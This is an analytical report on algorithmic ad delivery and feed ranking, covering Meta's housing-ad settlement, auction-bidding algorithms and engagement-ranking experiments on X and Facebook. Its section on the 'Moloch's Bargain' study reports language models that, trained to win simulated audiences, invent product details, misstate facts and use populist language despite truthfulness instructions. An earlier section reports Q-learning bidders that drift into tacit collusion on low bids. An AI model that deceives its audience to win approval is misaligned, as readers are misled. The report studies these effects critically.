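The settlement was meant to give people a fair chance of seeing housing ads regardless of race or sex. Variance is a proxy for this, and Meta can meet the targets without achieving it. Imana and colleagues point out that variance is calculated from impressions, not from the number of people who see an ad. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance against an equal baseline is zero.

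The settlement also allows levelling down, which makes groups equal by giving the better-served group less. Suppose an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, and the baseline is an equal split. Cutting the women's impressions to 400 reduces the variance from 0.1 to zero, but no more men see the ad. The hair product results suggest that this happens in practice. Meta may not have intended it, since a model trained to reduce variance can do so by lowering bids. If that is the explanation, the remedy for skewed delivery has itself produced behaviour that no designer specified.

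Meta could also apply the system only to small advertisers. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million, and 19% of ads with over 1,000 impressions may exceed the 10% threshold for race. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political ads on Meta. The largest 19% of those ads had 79% of the impressions, compared with about 19% for a random sample of the same size. Housing ads may not follow the same pattern, and there is no evidence that Meta has favoured small ads in this way.

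In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) adds that the system covers only race and sex, although the lawsuit also concerned traits such as disability and national origin. The system also ignores combinations of traits. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the baseline. An ad whose audience is half Black women and half white men has zero variance by race and by sex, even though no Black men or white women see it.

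Imana and colleagues recommend counting people instead of impressions, requiring that total impressions not fall, and setting separate targets for ads of different sizes. These changes would close the gaps they identified, but the system would still ignore combinations of traits, and estimates of race would still contain errors.

### Giving each group its own budget

A simpler remedy is to divide an ad's budget between groups. Imana and colleagues ran four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group, and so cost less per person.

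A campaign open only to women spends its whole budget on women, so the platform cannot shift the money to men even if it predicts that women will have little interest in the ad. But splitting a budget equally between a men's campaign and a women's campaign does not guarantee equal delivery. If 1,000 impressions cost $10 for men and $12.50 for women, $5 buys 500 impressions for men but only 400 for women. The advertiser would have to spend more on the women's campaign to get the same number of impressions.

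US advertisers cannot split budgets this way for housing, job or credit ads, because platforms do not let them target those ads by sex or race. Allowing such targeting would bring back one of the practices that the Justice Department sued over. Meta could split the budgets for them, using data it already has.

The state agency that worked with Corpus and Koenecke could target its ads for small-business owners by sex, because the ads were not in a restricted category. But Google does not let advertisers target people whose sex it lists as unknown, so separate campaigns for men and women leave these people out. Corpus and Koenecke designed a budget split that included them. It produced less skew than a campaign that ignored sex, and cost less than one that targeted only men and women.

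Advertisers who split budgets can also define fair delivery for themselves. Meta's system is designed to match the people who already use its platforms, whereas a public agency may want to match the population of its state. An agency might also care about traits that Meta's system does not measure, such as language. Corpus and Koenecke cite a Californian nutrition-benefit campaign that reached too few Spanish speakers.

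### The end of court oversight

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight of Meta would last until 27 June 2026. The settlement's requirements applied only until then, so unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system. The government's promise not to sue over the same allegations had the same time limit.

Meta could still run the system voluntarily, but it is unclear whether it does. Corpus and Koenecke described it as operating in May 2026, a month before the settlement's term ended. The official records are older. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* dates from January 2025. The latest review listed in its *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* is Guidehouse's report of October 2024, although the settlement required one every four months.

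### Rulings on job ads in Europe

Global Witness, a British campaign group, bought Facebook ads for real job vacancies using neutral words and pictures. The American television station KVIA reported that the ads for mechanics went mostly to men and the ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Global Witness found similar patterns in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, Britain and South Africa.

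In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears discrimination complaints, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* cites the decision as Opinion 2025-17. According to KVIA, the Institute ruled that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, and that Meta must revise the algorithm.

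Unlike the 2021 American audit, the Global Witness tests did not pair jobs that required similar qualifications, so they cannot rule out that Facebook was showing each ad to people qualified for the job. The Dutch decision dealt with this problem by leaving it to Meta to provide the evidence.

Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights group behind the Dutch complaint, said in an October 2026 interview (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used sex, along with age, location and interests. The tests had also found differences by age, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

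France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to correct the problem. Global Witness had brought the case with two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. Meta rejected the decision the following month, as Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Outsiders could buy the same kinds of job ads again to check whether delivery has changed.

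## How advertisers, creators and bidding programs adapt to the system

Advertisers and publishers learn from Meta's platform, as Meta itself does. Advertisers' bidding programs adjust to what they win and pay, and publishers adjust their posts to the reach they get. Each adjustment changes the data that the other parties learn from. This can produce low bids or angrier posts across a whole market, even though nobody could find the cause by examining one program.

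### Two programs that learn to bid low

Most online ad auctions use one of two formats. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so an advertiser does best to bid exactly what the ad space is worth to it. A lower bid might lose the auction and would never reduce the price. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an advertiser has to bid less than the space is worth to make a profit, and guess how much less.

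Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two programs that bid against each other a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. Each program could choose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95, and a tie gave each an even chance of winning. Standard theory predicts that both will bid at or just below 0.95 in either auction format, because a program that bids less can gain by slightly outbidding its rival.

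The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept an estimate, Q(b), of the long-run profit from making bid b. After each auction it updated the estimate for the bid it had just made:

Q(b) ← 0.95 Q(b) + 0.05 (r + 0.99 max Q)

Here r is the profit from that auction (1 minus the price for the winner, zero for the loser), and max Q is the highest of the program's 19 estimates. The program usually made the bid with the highest estimate, but occasionally tried one at random. It did not see its rival's bids or keep a record of past auctions.

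Over 1,000 runs, the winner of a second-price auction ended up paying 0.95 on average, as theory predicts. In first-price auctions, the average was 0.24.

### Why the low bids last

Suppose both programs bid 0.20 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and makes 0.80 when it wins, an average of 0.40 per auction. According to Banchio and Skrzypacz, what follows is roughly this:

1. Program A happens to try 0.25. It now wins every time and makes 0.75, so it switches to that bid.
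2. Program B keeps losing at 0.20, so its estimate for that bid falls and it tries others. A bid of 0.60 would win but make only 0.40, while 0.30 would make 0.70. B therefore learns to stay close to A's bid.
3. At some point both bid 0.25. Each wins half the time again, but now makes only 0.375 on average.
4. A's estimate for 0.25 sinks. Its estimate for 0.20 still dates from when that bid made 0.40, because A updates only the bids it makes. A goes back to 0.20, and sooner or later B does too.

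Banchio and Skrzypacz offer this as intuition rather than proof, because it is hard to trace exactly how two programs interact when each can choose among 19 bids. When they let the programs keep experimenting for 100 million auctions, bids in the first-price auctions moved among several low levels without settling on one.

The second-price format does not push bids down in this way. If B bids 0.20, A pays 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so A has no reason to stay close to B. B then has to bid much higher to win, and the programs' bids tend to converge at higher and higher levels.

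Further simulations support this explanation. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started both programs at 0.40, bids rose to the top in second-price auctions but stayed low in first-price auctions. Letting the programs experiment only one step up or down made little difference, so they were not simply failing to find profitable bids. But adding an artificial pull towards lower bids produced low bids in second-price auctions too.

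Economists call such an outcome tacit collusion, because prices resemble a cartel's although nobody has agreed to anything. Neither program threatens or punishes the other. Against a rival that always bid 0.20, a Q-learning program would learn to bid 0.25 and win every auction, so either program would look like a capable competitor if tested alone. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that tacit collusion is a problem for antitrust law, which generally requires an agreement.

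### Telling bidders the price to beat

When Google moved its display-ad auctions to the first-price format in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. A bidding program can use this information to work out what each of its 19 possible bids would have earned, and update its estimates for all of them at once.

This removes the fourth step. Once both programs have moved to 0.25, every auction shows that 0.20 would have lost, so the estimate for 0.20 falls towards that of a bid that never wins. Neither program returns to 0.20, and the next increase starts from 0.25. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, bids rose to near the competitive level.

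The information is accurate, but it leaves the bidders much worse off. Each bidder makes an average of 0.38 per auction when the price is 0.24, but only 0.025 when it is 0.95. The calculation holds the rival's bid fixed, so it ignores the possibility that both bidders could lower their bids together.

Later simulations suggest that the low bids depend heavily on details of the programs. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) found that the bids depended on the programs' initial estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set very high to encourage experimentation. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the auction format made almost no difference to revenue in a basic test with Q-learning, but second-price auctions earned more with two other kinds of learning program, and first-price auctions earned more with programs that pace their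 spending.

Theoretical results rule out collusion only for some kinds of bidding program. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) reviews proofs that some learning bidders reach the competitive outcome in first-price auctions. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) identifies a class of learners that cannot collude. But low regret alone does not rule out collusive prices, because it means only that a program did not do much worse than it would have with the best fixed choice, given what its rivals actually did.

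### Evidence from real markets

Bidders in real ad auctions adapt to the format, but the evidence does not show that they collude. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) examines four groups of websites that switched from second-price to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2020, comparing each group with websites that had not switched. Prices jumped by 25% to 70% after the switch, probably because many bidders kept bidding the full value of the space. After the three later switches, the increase tended to fade within 30 to 60 days, although some of these estimates are uncertain. In three of the four cases, prices rose less for advertisers who used the exchange's own bidding program.

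In some of Goke and colleagues' analyses, first-price and second-price auctions ended up at about the same price. If Banchio and Skrzypacz's result carried over directly to these auctions, the first-price ones would have ended up far cheaper. But this comparison is only a weak test for collusion, because the data contain no losing bids and the real auctions were far more complex than a contest between two identical programs.

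The evidence is stronger for programs that set the prices of goods. *Who Leads and Who Collects* calls the evidence that they raise prices in practice "substantial", though most research on them concerns markets with two identical firms. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) cites research that found higher margins at German petrol stations and higher rents in American apartment buildings.

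Tacit collusion can also lower prices. Zhao and Berman simulated sellers whose programs set both a product's price and a bid for the sponsored place at the top of the search results. If many shoppers look only at the first few results, competition for that place raises advertising costs, which sellers pass on to shoppers. The programs learned to keep their ad bids low, and prices settled below the competitive level. When the simulated platform raised its minimum bid to recover the lost revenue, the programs coordinated on low bids even more. Raising the commission on sales was a better way to recover the revenue.

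Zhao and Berman then examined about 2 million products on Amazon. Prices were higher in markets with more algorithmic sellers when shoppers seemed to look through many results, and lower when shoppers seemed to look through few. This fits the simulation, but they had to infer which sellers used algorithms. They counted a seller as algorithmic if its price moved with the market average, which could also happen without an algorithm if sellers' costs changed together.

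### Ranking as selection on what people post

A feed's ranking formula affects creators much as an auction format affects bidders. Creators see which of their posts spread and make more like them. Those whose posts do not spread may give up. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in a Harvard journal, argues that this makes ranking a "selection environment" that gradually changes the messages available to everyone.

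A small advantage in reach can considerably change what creators post. Suppose that 10% of posts are angry and the rest are calm, that an angry post reaches 1.5 times as many people as a calm one, and that creators make each kind of post in proportion to its total reach the month before. The ratio of angry to calm posts then grows by half every month. Angry posts make up 46% of posts after five months and 86% after ten, even though the ranking formula and readers' tastes have stayed the same.

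Clementson argues that this is why small or mixed effects on readers' opinions in short experiments do not rule out serious harm. The argument also applies to the A/B tests that platforms use to choose a ranker. If 1% of viewers get a new ranker that favours angry posts, creators have little reason to change what they make, so both groups choose from the same supply of posts. The supply changes only after the platform launches the new ranker for everyone, when no comparison group remains.

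Kevin Munger goes further in his newsletter *Never Met a Science*, arguing that feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. It is harder to show that ranking, rather than the audience itself, drives this feedback, because creators would learn from likes and comments even in a feed sorted by time. A large change to one platform's ranking formula gives better evidence of ranking's influence.

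### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, especially of video. He said research had linked passive viewing to lower well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared people would eventually leave.

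Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, a message or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The measure counted a quarrel the same as a friendly conversation. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new formula rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of remarks that nearly all white people supposedly make, which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any adjustment. Peretti wrote that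 his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", while their posts about animals and self-care had trouble spreading.

Peretti had a commercial interest in the matter, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. Other publishers lost more, including Breitbart (46%) and the local news site Topix (53%). But political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal Facebook report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties had found that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

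These estimates come from people who had reason to blame Facebook, and there is no comparison group to show how the parties would otherwise have behaved. But Facebook's data scientists believed the complaints. They wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares. The change had some of its intended effects: time on the site fell, the decline in comments slowed, and people found posts from close contacts more meaningful. Yet in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

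Facebook's engineers chose the ranking weights, and each party and publisher chose its own posts, but nobody designed the general shift towards outrage. A publisher that avoided outrage would mainly have lost readers to publishers that used it.

### What Facebook changed

Facebook had given emoji reactions five times the weight of a like since 2017, and some staff had doubts early on. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a screenshot in which an employee, playing devil's advocate, asked what the fivefold weight would do to the feed. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that a staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic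 posts.

Managers rejected several proposals in 2019 to give some emoji less weight than others. Facebook lowered the weights in stages:

| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

After the last step, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off after all.

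The "angry" button probably played a smaller part than the Post's headline suggests. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the fivefold weight applied to all the new emoji. "Angry" was also the least used of them, with 429 million clicks a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. With each emoji click worth five points and each like worth one, "angry" earned about 2 billion points a week, while "love" and likes together earned 118 billion. Angry clicks could still determine how widely particular posts spread, but comments and reshares seem more likely to have caused the wider shift.

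Facebook was slower to change how it treated reshares. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. Reducing this boost cut the spread of false content in tests, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health posts. An employee, Anna Stepanov, then presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend the change. By her account, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

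In reply to the reporting, Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, said people find ways to exploit any optimisation and the company has a team to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook created these divisions, but the internal reports made the narrower claim that its formula had changed what parties and publishers posted.

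### Language models trained to win an audience

Publishers took months to learn what the new formula rewarded, but a language model can learn from an audience's choices much faster. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models learn this way by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story, and twenty simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using a different personal profile for each.

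El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of each version. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
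|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news story reported at least 78. Both models also used populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour in posts more often, even though they were instructed to be truthful.

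The size of the effect varies widely. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 items per task. If each model wrote one message per item, false posts by Qwen rose from about 17 to 49, but misleading pitches by Llama rose only from about 23 to 27. False content in Llama's social media posts fell. The abstract makes the trade-off look more uniform than it is because it pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another, such as Llama's 4.9-point gain in the election task with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

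The simulated audience's preferences seem fairly realistic in at least one task. When human participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated result. But El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might know enough to punish invented claims. A shopper who receives a case that isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, and the simulation includes neither response.

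El and Zou describe their results as a possible "race to the bottom". This is plausible, because a seller whose rival trains its model loses customers and has a reason to train its own. If both train equally well, each is back at half the sales, with more misleading pitches than before. However, the experiment did not include such a race. Both versions in each training comparison came from the same model, and no rival changed its behaviour in response. The results are therefore good evidence that training on an audience's choices can increase deception, but only indirect evidence about competition. A direct test would retrain several models repeatedly against one another, with customers who remember which sellers misled them.

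## What engagement ranking shows people and how it affects them

Engagement ranking orders a feed by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or linger. A common complaint is that it fills feeds with angry posts and so makes people more hostile about politics. This is right only if three things are true. The ranking must show people more angry posts than they would otherwise see, which researchers call amplification. Those posts must change what people think or do. And the ranking must be responsible, rather than people's own choices about whom to follow and what to watch.

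Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for the others. A ranker could double the share of angry posts without changing anyone's opinions, and a feed could be full of angry posts only because the user follows angry people.

### What Twitter's ranking added

Researchers usually measure amplification against a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made this comparison with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then rated all of these tweets in random order.

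In the Knight First Amendment Institute's earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets that the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the author's political opponents appeared in 46% of the political tweets that the algorithm picked and 38% of those in the chronological feed. The ranking made feeds angrier, but more than half of the political tweets would have been angry without it.

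The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in participants' ratings. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | |
| Reader's view of the other political side | | −0.17 |
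| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers of Twitter's ranked feed felt more of every emotion the survey covered. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the feed would leave them happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankers bring users back. Readers liked the posts the algorithm chose very slightly better overall but liked the political ones less, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the site.

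Tweets from the other political side made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one. The share from the reader's own side was also higher in the ranked feed, but by less (50% compared with 48%). These results do not support the idea of a filter bubble, in which a ranker hides opposing views.

Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they had to judge every tweet, whereas users normally scroll past many. GPT-4 labelled the tweets separately and produced the same overall pattern, so the results do not depend on how readers perceived an author's tone. Some of the 52% in the chronological baseline could also be an older effect of ranking, because people may have followed some accounts after the algorithm showed them, and authors may have learned to write what it rewards.

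### Other feeds, other tilts

Later in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, collected 268,532 posts from each kind of feed on X:

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
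| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The largest changes by far were the loss of more than half the posts from news organisations and the increase in entertainment. The tilt towards conservative posts was small, and liberal posts remained almost twice as common. Gauthier and colleagues note that X's algorithm may reflect its owner's preferences, in which case the tilt would have been intended. But an earlier study had found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, so his preferences are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

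Facebook's ranking had a different effect on political content. In a 2020 experiment, researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to a summary of the experiment, the amount of political and untrustworthy content rose on both platforms, so the ranking had been limiting it. Uncivil content fell on Facebook, where the ranking had been promoting it. Engagement ranking therefore has no fixed political effect, and its results on one platform do not reliably predict its results on another.

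### Posts that people answer in anger

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) estimated which values made X's algorithm more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The study did not measure anger, although several news sites cited it in August 2026 when reporting that X promotes "ragebait", among them Engadget, in Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026).

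The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the algorithm's. A correlation of 1 would mean that X most promoted the values the person cared about most, and −1 would mean the reverse. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had an average correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The average was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

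Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. Their replies followed their values much less closely, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values than to posts that fitted them. Only 6.8% of recorded actions were replies, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum weight, 7 replies would count for 189 points and 93 likes for 93. A few arguments could therefore affect the ranking more than everything a person enjoyed, and the ranker could then show them more posts to argue with.

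The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of people's own actions covers 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the evidence rests on about 65 replies. The study also did not change anyone's feed. Epstein told 404 Media that he could not say why the mismatch was greater for Democrats (Gault, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike, or X may contain more right-wing posts. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had since cut recommendations of such content about tenfold, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026).

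If the feedback loop exists, engineers specified part of it. They set the weight on replies by hand, as Facebook's engineers did in 2018, and the ranker learned which posts would provoke replies.

### A feed built from people's own answers

Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's twenty or so tweets as 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's choice.

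However, nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and tweets from the other side became rarer. Readers' opinions of their opponents were not significantly better than with Twitter's ranking. Some of the improvement in mood was also to be expected, because the same people had said in the same sitting how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted more like it.

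The method worked better when Milli and colleagues broke ties in score by putting the less hostile tweets first instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. The test can't show what a platform could achieve with its full supply of posts, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and the engagement ranker had picked half of them.

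Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), he warns that the extension could do little more than echo people's tastes, which is roughly what happened in the Twitter test.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran the largest experiments on whether feeds change attitudes. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and the mix of posts they saw changed considerably. Their political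 attitudes and polarisation did not measurably change.

Two companion experiments on Facebook also found no measurable effect on attitudes. One cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and the other removed reshared posts.

In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputed what these results mean. They argued that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. The comparison group therefore did not have Facebook's usual algorithm. This seriously weakens any defence of that algorithm based on the results, but it does not explain why such a large change in people's feeds had so little effect on their views.

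Another objection is that participants had already used ranked feeds for years, so the experiments tested whether removing the algorithm reverses its effects. People may keep opinions, habits and followed accounts that they acquired because of the algorithm.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested this objection on X, without the company's involvement. X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had used the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

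| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Found investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

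Switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the policy and news questions. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. People who switched it on ended up with views similar to those of people who had used it all along, as we would expect if the long-term users had already gone through the same change.

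People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, which suggests how the effect could last. Gauthier and colleagues found that a chronological feed would show these people 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would show people who had never switched, so turning the algorithm off again would not remove those posts.

This is good evidence that X's algorithm changed some opinions in 2023, but how far the finding extends is uncertain. The people who switched the algorithm on came from the quarter of participants who had previously chosen to avoid it, and they may have reacted differently from other users for reasons the researchers could not measure. The effect also seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect partisanship or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's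 supporters), so the results do not support the popular claim that ranking makes people hate their opponents. For people who switched it on, the estimated effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation was −0.004 standard deviations.

### A week with less partisan hostility

A feed algorithm changes many things at once, so harmful and harmless changes might cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed exposure to only one kind of post. *Science* published the experiment in 2025.

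The researchers' extension intercepted X's feed as the page loaded, and a language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. Participants saw an unchanged feed for three days. For the next seven, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the page or inserted extra ones, while control groups kept their normal order. The experiment did not change the rest of X's ranking, the accounts people followed or the posts others wrote.

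The 1,256 people who finished the experiment, in July and August 2024, rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth, day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
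| Change in anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that Americans' feelings towards the other party normally change by about two degrees in three years. This comparison shows the size of the effect, not how long it lasts. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be tiny. The two treatments also had effects of about the same size, which is odd because the extension pushed down an average of 85 posts per person per day and added only 11. This may be because the added posts matched the participant's own politics, while the ones it pushed down came from both sides. Still, the two effects ran in opposite directions, as predicted. About three-quarters of participants also said they had noticed no change to their experience, so probably few of them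 guessed what the researchers wanted to hear.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect people, but not that engagement ranking puts them in the feed. Hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones, so a ranker might promote hostility by promoting politics. The Twitter audit found that ranking raised the hostile share of political tweets from 38% to 46%, an increase of about a fifth, which is close to the 23% that Piccardi and colleagues added. This would suggest that ranking cools feelings by a degree or two, but the two studies defined hostility differently, and seven weeks of X's actual algorithm had no detectable effect on polarisation.

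Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant loss of engagement, but their suggestion that platforms could reduce hostility with little downside is too optimistic. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% among controls. This difference could be due to chance, but if real, it is a 16% drop, and platforms routinely choose between rankers on differences of less than 1%. They would need a much larger test to rule out a loss that matters to them.

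### Separating recommendation from taste on YouTube

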